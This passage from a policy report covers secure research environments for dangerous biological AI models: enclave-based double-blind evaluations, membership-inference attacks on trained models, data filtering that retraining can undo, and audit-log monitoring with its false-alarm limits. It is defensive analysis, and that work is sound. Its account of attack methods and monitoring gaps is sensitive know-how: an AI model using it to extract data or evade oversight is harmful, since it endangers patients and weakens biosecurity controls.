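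The most serious weakness they report is that jobs using the fast network run with broad permissions, which "undermines the intent of the isolation model". A dishonest researcher could submit such jobs, which matters a great deal if the tenancy holds dangerous weights. The system also has to delete finished jobs to free their labels for new ones, and the engineers are still looking for a way to keep the records for auditors. One component, originally written for farm sensors, had received no updates for more than a year.

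FRIDGE has been shown to work, but the accounts published up to late 2026 do not describe a regular service. The developers had a trial version on Dawn in 2025, and the detailed tests were run on Isambard-AI. DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE* describes a 12-month, £487,300 follow-on project that will connect TREs at King's and the Turing to both supercomputers. Its researchers will analyse heart scans, breast cancer samples and brain scans. O'Reilly also wants a route for researchers without a TRE, and a way to expand to hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers.

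### Hiding the work from the machine's owner

Watson and colleagues write that a FRIDGE tenancy is "opaque" to the host, but O'Reilly concedes that the host could still look inside if it broke its agreement, and says this protection may not be enough for highly sensitive data. A planned extension called TRUSTEE would add hardware enclaves, which shield code and data even from the machine's administrators.

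An enclave is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether it is genuine or what it is running. Attestation solves this with a signed statement from the hardware showing which code it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
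2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. An administrator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing these fingerprints.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software she expects. She also checks that the report contains a number she has just supplied, so that nobody can fool her with an old report.
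5. If everything matches, she sends her data over an encrypted connection tied to that report.

She can't learn what the software does from its fingerprint alone. Ideally, its developers publish source code that anyone can rebuild to get the same fingerprint. She or someone she trusts also has to read the code, because a genuine enclave will run any program she approves, even one that copies her data to the internet.

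If the chip is genuine and the software is sound, the machine's owner cannot read the data or secretly change the program without the manufacturer's help. Researchers have found flaws in enclaves, so users need a way to stop trusting a vulnerable version, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) explains.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Enclaves can also help when two organisations want to keep information from each other. An AI company doesn't want to give its weights to an outside evaluator, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal its questions, because the company could train the model on them and, in biology, because they may contain hazardous information.

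*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of secure enclaves by the non-profit OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic and the institute used harmless substitutes for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public language model, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions.

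Each side put its material on its own server, along with a made-up version in the same format. A researcher could write the test code using the made-up versions, without seeing the real model or questions. Both sides then read the code and the rules for its use, checked the attestation of an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, and gave their approval. The model and questions travelled over encrypted connections to the enclave, which ran the test and sent the result to the researcher. The enclave then deleted what remained and shut down.

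Beers and Toner (2025) say in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the run took under two hours. The organisers report a much shorter time of 28 minutes to write and approve the test with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to transfer the material, run the test and return the result. Either way, the computing for this tiny test was quick, and human work took up most of the time.

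The trial protected less information than a real one would need to. Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could read the institute's test code and that the researcher could see the full design of GPT-2. This did no harm because the material was public, but a company might refuse to reveal the design of its newest model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve the main goal of having two organisations protect material that was actually confidential.

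OpenMined and Google went further in a 2026 pilot, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from an industry safety benchmark and covered subjects including biological and chemical hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or answers.

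This is much better evidence than the GPT-2 trial, since both sides had real secrets to protect. However, Trask and Messing's team admits several gaps. The method lets a company hide parts of its code if software can confirm that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Google's system contained proprietary functions that the team could not fit into this scheme, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system and get the same fingerprint.

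Google also owned the cloud where the test ran, and Google services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore relied on the company it was testing for part of the proof that the test was private. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would remove much of this reliance.

### What a frontier model would need

The Gemini test ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The Bristol team ran a version of Llama that uses roughly one byte for each of its 405 billion parameters, so its weights alone would fill the memory of more than five such processors. Trask and Messing's team expect frontier models to exceed trillions of parameters, which would require a large group of enclaves with encrypted connections between them. In 2025, *Attestable Audits* listed the lack of support for multiple graphics processors as a limitation of this approach.

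The enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, according to the figure OpenMined's team cites. At a larger scale, the partners would also have to schedule long runs, track their progress and agree who pays for them. The company would need a way to hide the model's design from the evaluator while still providing enough information to write a useful test.

Human review will be harder to speed up than the computing. Participants in the GPT-2 trial found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and they wanted something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. A virologist could use such a symbol to confirm that an enclave is genuine, but somebody with the right skills would still have to read a company's thousand lines of test code to check whether they leak her data.

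### Whom the user has to trust

FRIDGE relies mostly on organisations keeping their promises, whereas the enclave trials relied more on hardware and on both sides reading the code.

| Who could cause a leak | FRIDGE | Enclave shared by two parties |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the computer | Could look inside, but would break its agreement | Cannot look inside without the chip manufacturer's help |
| Chip manufacturer | Has no special role in protecting the data | Must protect its keys and certify only genuine chips |
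| TRE operator | Controls users, software and the release of results | Has no built-in role |
| Researcher | Can explore the data within an approved project | Can run only code that both sides approve |
| Software developers | Must keep the tenancy sealed | Must make sure approved programs cannot leak data |

FRIDGE is more practical than enclaves for exploratory research. A biologist investigating why a model fails may change her code twenty times in an afternoon, and she cannot ask a company to approve every version. Enclaves suit fixed tests, such as checking whether a new model has a particular dangerous ability. TRUSTEE would combine the two by putting enclaves inside a FRIDGE tenancy, so the researcher could keep her workspace without having to trust Bristol's administrators. King's would still control the TRE and could admit the wrong person.

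### Which kinds of access are most dangerous

The amount of protection a model needs depends on what users can do with it. RUSI brought together developers, evaluators and security specialists for three workshops in late 2025 to work this out for outside testing of AI models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, turned their judgements into a matrix of eight kinds of access and the harm that each could enable. They rate a risk as high if the access is a main route to the harm, medium if it helps considerably, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

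| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Use for real-world harm | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Seeing the training data | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
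| Access to the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

The ability to change a model ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, because a user can remove safeguards or insert hidden behaviour. A university should therefore separate permission to retrain a model in its TRE from permission to run it, and let most users only run it. Even asking the model questions carries some risk, because a user can train an imitation of it on a large number of its answers.

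Hurel and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers could download a model. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A TRE that blocked the export of weights would have made the leak much less likely.

The ratings are expert opinion, which the RUSI team calls indicative. Google supported the work. The team excluded specialised models, so the matrix may not fit a biological model well. A tool that predicts how a virus will behave can be dangerous in the hands of someone who only asks it questions, and it has no safeguards to remove.

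The RUSI team recommends enclaves to protect against theft and accidental exposure. To stop people from using a model for real-world harm, it recommends vetting, clearance-based access, and rules for reporting dangerous abilities, but not enclaves.

### The cost of secure processors

Secure projects have to compete with other projects for the same processors. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on a government-commissioned evaluation of AIRR, whose first stage had £250 million of investment. Researchers at 43 British universities used AIRR for 414 projects. Its two supercomputers had enough capacity to meet demand during the period studied, but the evaluators warned that capacity appeared to be starting to constrain demand as the government allocated time to more users, including start-ups.

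OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) records a government commitment of £1 billion to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. But Salmon describes another report's forecast that British demand for AI computing will rise roughly thirtyfold, from 33–40 billion processor-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. That forecast includes industry and is very uncertain, but if it is close to right, even the expanded AIRR will have to turn projects away.

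These figures are for AI computing in general, and a secure project can use processors less efficiently. The Bristol team reserved machines for its tests so that no ordinary job could run on them. If a TRE keeps such a reservation while its researchers write code or wait for approval, expensive processors sit idle. Hosting one large model is affordable, since Llama occupied eight of Isambard-AI's 5,448 processors, about 0.15%. Training a model, or reserving machines for dozens of small projects, would cost much more.

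Enclaves could add another restriction, because not every processor supports them. The TRUSTEE team still has to evaluate what current processors can do and whether enclaves work well in a supercomputer. A university that expects to hold dangerous models should answer these questions before it buys hardware.

Staff are another expense. Trask and Messing's team found that legal agreements and code review now delay private evaluations more than computing does. An expanded AIRR will not supply the code reviewers or virologists that a TRE for dangerous biology needs.

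### What an approved user could still do

FRIDGE's isolation does not stop an insider, such as a postdoctoral researcher who passes every check but wants to use a virus model to cause harm. That still depends on the output checkers at her own TRE.

OpenMined's method restricts a researcher more, since she can run only approved code and receive only what that code returns. But a harmful purpose may be no easier to see in her code than in her results, and secrecy may even help her hide it. In the Gemini pilot, Google could not see the prompts or answers, so it could not have noticed a suspicious pattern. Carter and Butchello's looser conditions for hosted access depend on the provider being able to notice such patterns. A developer that lets a university test a dangerous biological model in this way should insist on automatic screening inside the enclave, although nobody yet has a reliable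 way to do it.

The engineers have shown that isolated tenancies and shared enclaves can be built and can run real models, but not that either would stop a determined misuser. The eavesdropper in Bristol was a program outside the protected job, and the evaluators in the enclave trials were cooperating with the developers. In a better test, a red team (specialists paid to act as attackers) would get approved accounts and a harmless model. The team would try to take out a result that stands in for a dangerous design, perhaps by splitting it across several files or hiding it in an ordinary table. Output checkers who don't know which users are attackers would try to catch it.

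## Experiments on what trained models reveal and what withheld data prevents

Output checkers mostly see tables and graphs, but a researcher who has trained an AI model in a TRE will often want to take out the model. Two kinds of experiment help TREs decide whether to allow this. Computer scientists have tested privacy by attacking trained models to find out whether they reveal whose records were in the training data. AI developers have studied the risk of misuse by leaving data on viruses out of a model's training and measuring how much less capable it became. The privacy experiments are far more numerous and have already produced software that a TRE can use.

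### Why a checker cannot read a model

A checker can see when a cell in a table describes only three people, but a trained model is a file of numbers, often millions of them, and she cannot look up what any one of them means. Even simple models become hard to check when many are combined. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is over 60 and then whether he smokes. A patient checker could count the people at the end of every branch. But a random forest combines dozens of such trees, and only one person may fit a particular combination of branches across the trees, even if each branch covers plenty of people.

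Some models contain the records they were trained on. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) explains that a nearest-neighbour model predicts by finding the most similar past cases, so its file has to include the training data. A support vector machine, another common type, keeps part of the data. A researcher who asks to export such a model may not know that it contains records. Someone could also hide records in a large model file on purpose.

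The same team had interviewed staff at 14 British TREs and six abroad about how they check models. None of the TREs had a mature process, and the manual checks they relied on were probably inadequate. Those interviews are several years old, and some TREs have since improved.

### Working out who was in the data

The best-studied attack is membership inference, an attempt to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients it treated for alcohol addiction. Anyone who can show that a politician was among them has learned about his addiction without seeing his record.

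The attack works because many models fit their training data too closely, a fault called overfitting. They then make more confident predictions about people in the training data than about strangers. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, used a strong version called the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. In the politician's case it would go roughly like this:

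1. The tester trains 100 stand-in models on samples of similar data.
2. She notes how large the prediction error for the politician is in models that trained on his record, and how large it is in models that did not.
3. She looks up the real model's error for him. If it fits the first group of errors much better, she concludes that he was a patient.

How a tester scores the results matters a great deal. Suppose a model was trained on the records of 10,000 patients, and a tester tries to distinguish them from 10,000 other people whose records she also has. Her test flags 500 of the patients (5%) and wrongly flags 10 of the others (0.1%). Random guessing that flagged 10 of the others would also flag about 10 patients, so her test does 50 times better than chance. Of the 510 people it flags, 98% were in the training data. Yet its average accuracy is only about 52%, because it misses the remaining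 9,500 patients. A checker who looked only at the average would pass the model and expose 500 people.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) criticises privacy research for concentrating on such averages. A TRE promises to protect each person, so its staff check every cell of a table.

The harm also depends on how many people the attacker has to choose from. If she ran the same test on the 10,000 patients and a million other residents of the region, it would flag 500 patients and 1,000 others, so only one flagged person in three would be a patient. But before the test, each person's chance of being a patient was about one in a hundred, so she would still have learned a lot.

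### What GRAIMATTER tested and recommended

GRAIMATTER, an eight-month British project in 2022, carried out the first detailed review of how TREs should check trained models. *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) summarises the project's findings for the public.

The project's researchers ran just over a million experiments on health records, with seven types of model and a wide range of settings. They compared realistic attacks with a worst case, in which the attacker already knows who was in the data and only has to learn how the model's answers about those people differ. No real attacker would need to run this worst-case attack, but it gives a rough upper limit on what a future attack might achieve. It exposed weaknesses in many models that had withstood a realistic attack. Some settings looked safe on one dataset, where the attack did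 no better than guessing, but failed completely on another.

That last result means a TRE can't test each type of model once and then approve it for everyone. GRAIMATTER advised TREs to attack each model before release, using records that the researchers have never had. A TRE therefore has to set some data aside before a project starts, because a membership test needs people who were definitely not in the training data. The researcher should also hand over her code and explain how she trained the model, so that staff can check simpler things, such as whether the model's file is suspiciously large compared with the data.

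GRAIMATTER also suggested an alternative to releasing the model, in which the TRE or another trusted organisation keeps it and outsiders send it questions. This arrangement, called hosted access, prevents "white box" attacks, which draw on details of how the model works. "Black box" attacks, which use only the model's answers, are still possible, but the host can look out for suspicious requests, such as a long run of nearly identical ones. Of GRAIMATTER's suggestions, hosted access applies best to dual-use models because the weights stay with the host.

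The project did not prescribe one set of controls for all TREs, partly because only an expert can interpret the tests. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, a paper on the risks for TRE managers, also describes checking models as specialist work with many unresolved issues. The need for an expert may be the main obstacle for a small TRE, though several TREs could share one.

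It is unclear how urgent the problem is. GRAIMATTER searched the literature for a real leak of personal data from a trained model and found none. It attributed this to how new such models were in health care. That was a fair explanation in 2022, but it becomes weaker the longer nobody reports a case.

### Simulated attacks before release

GRAIMATTER's software grew into SACRO-ML, a free package that Smith and colleagues designed to fit into a TRE's usual routine. Suppose a researcher is training a random forest to predict which heart patients will die in hospital. As she chooses her settings, SACRO-ML compares them with limits that the TRE has written into a file she cannot edit. The default setting lets a branch end with a single patient, so the package warns her that this is risky. She can then change the setting before spending days on training.

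When she has finished, she runs a command to request release. SACRO-ML checks whether she changed the settings after training, which could make a risky model look safe. It then attacks the model and writes a report for the output checker, who decides whether to release the model.

The package includes LiRA and a worst-case membership attack like GRAIMATTER's. It also tests for attribute inference, in which an attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to fill in the rest. If the attacker knows everything about a patient except whether he smokes, for example, the software tries both answers and checks which makes the model more confident. It does this for every patient in the training data, and then for patients outside it.

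If the software recovers the right answer for 30% of the patients in the training data and 20% of the patients outside it, the ratio is 1.5. Smith and colleagues count any ratio above 1 as a leak. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model had only learned a general pattern, such as smoking being common among people with lung disease. Researchers train models to find such patterns, so a TRE that treated every correct guess as a leak could never release a useful model.

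A follow-on project, SACRO, added more attacks, including some based on the rules that checkers already use for tables. According to SACRO's website, version 1.4.0 of the package improved support for PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. That matters for biology, where the large models are neural networks, but most of the published results are for simpler models.

### Results for three types of model

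LiRA takes a lot of computation because the tester has to train many stand-in models. Preen and Smith looked for warning signs that take less computation in three types of model: single decision trees, random forests, and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. They worked out simple rules from one set of intensive-care records, then used them to predict which settings would be among the riskiest fifth on five other datasets.

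| Type of model | Average accuracy of the rules | Riskiest settings that the rules caught | Flagged settings that really were among the riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.4% | 86–98% | 68–77% |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 87–95% | 80–87% |
| XGBoost | 94.1% | 78–94% | 76–92% |

A rule that called every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time, so the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The other columns are more informative, and show that the rules caught most of the riskiest settings but also raised some false alarms.

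Preen and Smith predicted only how settings rank by the amount they leak. The settings that leak most on one dataset tend to leak most on others, even if the amount varies a lot. This is consistent with GRAIMATTER, which found that a setting could be safe on one dataset and dangerous on another. A TRE can therefore tell researchers which settings to avoid, but it still has to test the finished model.

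The rules follow the same reasoning as checks on tables. For decision trees, the main rule flags settings that allow more than seven questions in a row and let a branch end with seven or fewer people. A tree sorts people into groups as a table does, and SecureLab refuses any table cell with fewer than ten people.

Avoiding the risky settings usually reduced the models' performance only slightly. Preen and Smith scored both the models and the attacks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For random forests on one dataset, ruling out the risky settings lowered the best model's score by 0.005 and the attack's score by 0.13. A researcher who insists on a risky setting should have to show that she needs it.

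The experiments also included some quick checks on finished models, such as whether any group was too small or whether the model was completely certain about some people. When these checks together found a problem, LiRA almost always found one too, but LiRA also often succeeded when they found none. The checks can therefore give good reason to refuse a model's release, but not to approve it.

LiRA's results also need careful interpretation. Across about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model and settings, only 451 results were statistically significant under one strict limit on false alarms, and only 97 under a stricter one. Small datasets probably explain much of this. One had 583 patients, whom Preen and Smith split into three groups, so 0.1% of the non-members was less than one person. A test that allows 10 false alarms among 10,000 people, as in the example above, needs far more records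 than many studies have. Another measure, which compares the attack's most and least confident guesses, gave significant results much more often.

Preen and Smith stress that none of their methods can certify a model as safe. A TRE can show that a model leaks under a known attack, but it cannot rule out that somebody will invent a better attack after the model has left, and it cannot recall the model if that happens.

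### Two policies on export

UK LLC lets no AI model leave its TRE, so it does not rely on such tests. Its policy has become stricter since December 2025, and the version dated 21 May 2026 also bars researchers from bringing in trained or partly trained models, weights and related training materials. Researchers may train models inside the TRE if the project has approval, but adding AI to an existing project requires a new application. UK LLC expects to relax the import rules as the risks become clearer.

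Dementias Platform UK, which runs a TRE for dementia research, has taken the opposite approach. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025), in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, describe a framework they developed in workshops with researchers, data owners and the public. Staff assess each model's risk before considering its release. If a model must stay inside the TRE, the TRE can host it securely so that others can still test it on their own data. Hotchkiss and colleagues cite good early feedback from the people involved, which shows that the framework is workable but not that the released models are safe.

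UK LLC's ban is easier to defend to participants because it does not depend on a test that cannot prove safety, but the Dementias Platform's approach is more useful to science. A TRE for dual-use models should probably copy UK LLC's policy on exports and the Dementias Platform's policy on hosting. It should not copy the ban on imports, because biologists will often want to retrain a public model on restricted data, and giving them a safe place to do that is one of the best reasons to build the TRE.

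### Leaving viruses out of the training data

A model can pass every privacy test and still help someone make a virus more dangerous. The main experimental evidence on preventing this comes from two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, which did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers left viral data out of training.

Bloomfield and colleagues report a noticeable drop on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then did poorly on tests of predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans, meaning how well a variant of a virus survives and multiplies. Later training on the kind of data that had been left out restored part of this ability.

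These measures are only indirect evidence of how much harm a model could enable. A benchmark shows how well a model's predictions match known results, but an attacker would need a design that works in a living body. An attacker may also have better tools than the model being tested. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that Evo 2 poses little risk even after retraining, because other public models already outperform it on some of the relevant tasks.

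Both developers also removed very broad groups of viral data, so the results cannot show how much a model gains from any one kind of viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic studies of what happens when developers include or exclude particular datasets.

A good study of this kind would resemble LiRA. Researchers would train several copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on a certain kind of data, and then compare what the copies can do. Training a hundred random forests on data from a few thousand patients is affordable, but training even two copies of a large genome model is a major expense. Researchers could begin with small models, though they would then have to guess whether the results hold for large ones.

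### Why the weights need control too

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo data filtering by training the model further on the excluded data. The viral genomes that Evo 2's developers excluded are mostly public, so filtering the data and then publishing the weights delays a capable person more than it stops them.

Control of the weights closes this gap because a user cannot retrain a model kept in a TRE or behind a hosted service without going through the provider. A hosted service that lets customers retrain a model should check the data they upload, or it will undo its own filtering.

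Restricting data still helps after a model's weights are public, because users cannot retrain the model on measurements they don't have. Bloomfield and colleagues add that good control of the most dangerous data would make it less worrying to release models openly. That seems right for new laboratory measurements, which few people hold. Restricting data does not help with genomes that anyone can download, where only the weights can still be controlled.

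Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents, which are AI systems that can write and run programs over many steps with little help, have made filtering weaker still. Developers who relied on filtering also relied, perhaps without saying so, on the time and expertise needed to retrain a biological model. Agents now supply much of that expertise, so filtering may soon stop very few people, where it once stopped everyone except specialists. They support this with a small demonstration that had no comparison group, so it does not measure how much an agent helps. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact amount, because agents keep improving while published weights stay the same.

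Agents may also help people build new models from scratch, and controls on existing weights would not prevent this. Three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, a leading predictor of protein structures. With good agents, a similar project might need fewer people and less time.

How dangerous this is depends on whether the data are harder to get than the programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, an earlier version, cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public collection of protein structures it was trained on took decades and about $12 billion to produce. If dangerous abilities also require expensive new measurements, an agent that writes perfect code will make little progress without them, and a TRE that holds them becomes more valuable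 as agents improve. If public data are enough, the TRE protects much less. Righetti and colleagues lean towards the view that data are a strong bottleneck, but they acknowledge real uncertainty and note that agents could also assemble datasets from results scattered across published articles.

They recommend that developers of powerful biological models verify who their users are instead of relying on filtering, and that governments protect new datasets of concern. Bloomfield and colleagues propose something similar, but this isn't independent support, because James Black is an author of both works.

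### Is there a test for misuse?

Preen and Smith acknowledge that privacy researchers have not agreed on a single score or pass mark. Researchers do agree that the test should be whether an attacker can learn about the people in the data. A TRE can run that test before a model leaves because its staff have the list of patients and can count how often an attack is correct.

Nobody has such a list for misuse. To find out whether a design for a more dangerous virus works, someone would have to make the virus, which a responsible tester cannot do. She has to use substitutes, such as problems whose answers scientists have already published, and judge how well the scores predict performance on more dangerous problems. She also has to consider that further training may raise a score that was low on the day of export, as Evo 2 showed.

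A good privacy result does not show that a model is safe from misuse. Overfitting makes a model leak training data, and careful training reduces overfitting. But careful training also usually makes a model better at new problems, which for a virus model may include dangerous ones. The methods that SACRO-ML encourages could therefore produce a model that protects patients' privacy very well but is more useful to an attacker.

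The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 tested for misuse before release, but few others do. Righetti and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to such testing, but that developers carried it out for fewer than 2.5% of model releases. Part of this gap is reasonable because many biological models are harmless, but without testing, developers have only their own impression of which ones are.

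Two proposals from 2026 point towards an exit test but don't specify one. Bloomfield and colleagues would have model cards list safety tests, but they don't say what score should keep a model inside the TRE. Righetti and colleagues want AI companies to test whether their coding agents can help people modify or build dangerous biological models. Those results would be useful, but they would assess the agent, and a university would still have to decide whether the biological model in its own TRE could leave. Newer work on model release from GRAIMATTER's successors is mainly about privacy. The University of Dundee's page *GRAIMATTER Guidelines and Resources for AI Model Access* lists two posters from autumn 2025 on a framework called RELEASE-AI, one of which is about protecting sensitive data from disclosure.

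A TRE could build a rough test from existing methods. Biosecurity experts would choose a confidential set of virus-related problems and score a model on them before and after a researcher trains it on restricted data. They would also score the best public models, since a model that does worse than those adds little danger. If the restricted data made the model clearly better than any public one, the TRE would keep the weights and offer hosted access.

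Such a test would have the same weakness as Preen and Smith's quick checks, but to a greater degree. A bad result would justify keeping the model inside the TRE, but a good result might only mean that the experts had chosen the wrong problems. The TRE should therefore keep the weights of any model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, whatever its score. The test would be most useful for models trained on less restricted data, such as BDL-1 genomes. Banning all exports of these models would hold back a lot of harmless work, but allowing exports without any check would let through a model like the retrained Evo 2.

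## Logs, model records and monitoring in working environments

Approved researchers can use a dangerous model inside a TRE even if it is never exported. Because staff cannot watch them constantly, the TRE relies on logs of what users do and on documents that describe each model and name whoever approved it. TREs for health data already keep such records, and a breach at UK Biobank in 2026 shows in unusual detail how much these records help when something goes wrong.

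### What goes into a log

An audit log records who did what and when, in a way that reveals later tampering. Eastern England SDE (2026) describes the records it keeps in a self-assessment from July 2026. A secure data environment (SDE) is the National Health Service's name for a TRE, and Cambridge University Hospitals hosts this one. Each user has a single account that staff can trace through the whole system. The system records which datasets users open, and a service desk tracks each request to take a file out. If an engineer gives herself extra privileges to decrypt a project's data, the service desk gets an alert.

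SATRE, the specification behind the self-assessment, requires a TRE to record totals such as the number of users and projects, but only recommends recording who opened which dataset and when. A TRE that holds a dual-use model should treat that recommendation as compulsory. It should also log which version of the model each user ran, whether they retrained it, and every new copy of the weights. Recording the model's answers would help an investigator most, but a log containing dangerous designs would need the same protection as the model.

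Logging stops at the edge of the TRE. The University of Leeds' *SATRE Self Assessment* treats the devices researchers connect from as out of scope for equipment tracking, and no log inside a TRE can show that a researcher photographed their screen.

A log is also of little use if the person it incriminates can rewrite it. The usual protection is to chain the entries together with hashes, the short fingerprints that enclaves also use to identify software. The system stores each entry with a hash computed from that entry and the hash before it:

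h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Suppose a log has 10,000 entries, and entry 500 shows that a user copied a set of weights at two in the morning. If she changes the entry to something harmless, it no longer matches its stored hash. She can compute a new hash, but the hash for entry 501 depends on the old one, so she would also have to recompute every hash from there to the end of the log.

An administrator who controls the whole log could change an entry and quickly recompute all the later hashes. To make this detectable, the TRE can send the latest hash every hour to an outside party, such as the university's auditors. A rewritten log will not match the hash the auditors hold. transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log* describes such methods as a way to prove that nobody has unexpectedly changed the data, and gives access logs for health records as one example.

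The chain protects whatever the system recorded, including mistakes. If a researcher lends her password to a colleague, the log will show the colleague's actions under her name. An action that no program logged will not appear. Bloomfield and colleagues write that logging has to work consistently across every tool and storage system, and that people often resist it because they expect extra administration.

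### Deterring, detecting and tracing

Logs can deter a user from misusing a model, help staff detect misuse while it happens, or let them trace it afterwards. A TRE may be good at one of these and poor at the others.

SecureLab tries to deter misuse with a notice that it is recording the session, which takes very little effort. The notice probably works on a researcher who is tempted to cut corners but wants to keep her career, and much less well on someone who is prepared to be caught or expects to be abroad by the time anyone reads the log.

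Detecting misuse in time requires someone to see the alert and be able to act on it within hours. Eastern England SDE supports its users during business hours on a best-efforts basis. If its security alerts have the same cover, one raised on Friday night could wait until Monday. The SDE has planned a simulated security incident but has not yet run it.

Tracing is still useful if it takes weeks, provided the log is complete and the TRE has kept it long enough. If a TRE traces the source of a privacy breach, it can warn the participants and demand that people delete their copies. If weights are stolen, tracing may identify the thief, but the thief may already have copied them many times. A TRE for dual-use models therefore depends more on detection than a health-data TRE does, and detection is the hardest of the three to do well.

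### A thousand false alarms

Staff cannot read every session, so software has to select the ones to review. Anomaly detection compares each session with what is normal for that user or project. Bloomfield and colleagues give the examples of a sudden surge in downloads, an unusual combination of datasets, and suspicious copying a week before someone leaves their job. Eastern England SDE has simpler alarms. Its cloud provider's tools flag possible security problems, and the platform reports sudden jumps in cost, which might indicate a large unapproved training run.

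Suppose a trusted research environment has 100,000 sessions in a year and 10 of them are misuse. A detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

If a staff member could settle each alarm in half an hour, the year's alarms would take about 500 hours, or roughly a third of her working time. Many TREs could spare that time. But a virologist may need to read code and results for half a day to decide whether someone is misusing a virus model. At four hours each, the same alarms would occupy more than two specialists full-time. They would spend nearly all of that time on innocent people and might well start to skim.

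How much a better detector helps depends on which errors it avoids. Catching every case of misuse would add only one true alarm. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 false alarms, and about one in twelve of the remaining alarms would be real.

Monitoring only the sessions that involve restricted models helps even more. If there are 2,000 of these sessions and they include all 10 cases of misuse, the original detector raises 9 true alarms and about 20 false ones. This is a good reason to sort models and data into tiers before buying monitoring software.

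False alarms also affect researchers' privacy. Suppose the 100,000 sessions belong to 1,000 researchers with 100 sessions each. If the false alarms fell at random, about 63% of honest researchers would set off at least one during the year. In practice they would fall more often on people with unusual habits, such as a student who works at night or a scientist who travels. Anomaly detection can raise an alarm without reading the content of anyone's work, which Bloomfield and colleagues count as an advantage, but somebody usually has to read the content to find out whether the alarm is real.

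Staff of a trusted research environment should tell users what it records, who may read the records and for how long. For most alarms, they should start by asking the researcher what she was doing, because suspending everyone who logs in from a hotel would punish about 110 innocent people for each guilty one. An attempt to copy model weights should lead to the session being blocked at once, since a question may warn a guilty user.

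These rates are hypothetical. Bloomfield and colleagues say that providers lack good baselines of normal activity, and suggest getting them from shared usage records or red teams. Attempts to cause mass harm may also be far rarer than ten a year. With only one a year, the detector would still raise about 1,000 false alarms and would have a 10% chance of missing the real case. It might do worse against an insider, because the activity of a virologist who runs a virus model for a harmful purpose during office hours can look exactly like that of her colleagues.

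### Documents that describe a model

A log of what someone did with a model means little to an overseer who doesn't know what the model can do. Four kinds of document fill this gap:

- A **model card** is a short standard document stating what a model was trained on, what it can do, how it was tested and what uses are barred.
- A **datasheet** describes a dataset in a similar way, including how and why someone collected it.
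- A **statement of data origin**, also called a provenance record, traces where data came from and what people have done to them since.
- A **register** lists the models or projects that a TRE has approved.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a TRE for pathogen data could require researchers to state where their data came from and any biosecurity concerns they have identified. Its model cards could also list safeguards that developers must agree to use when they deploy a model.

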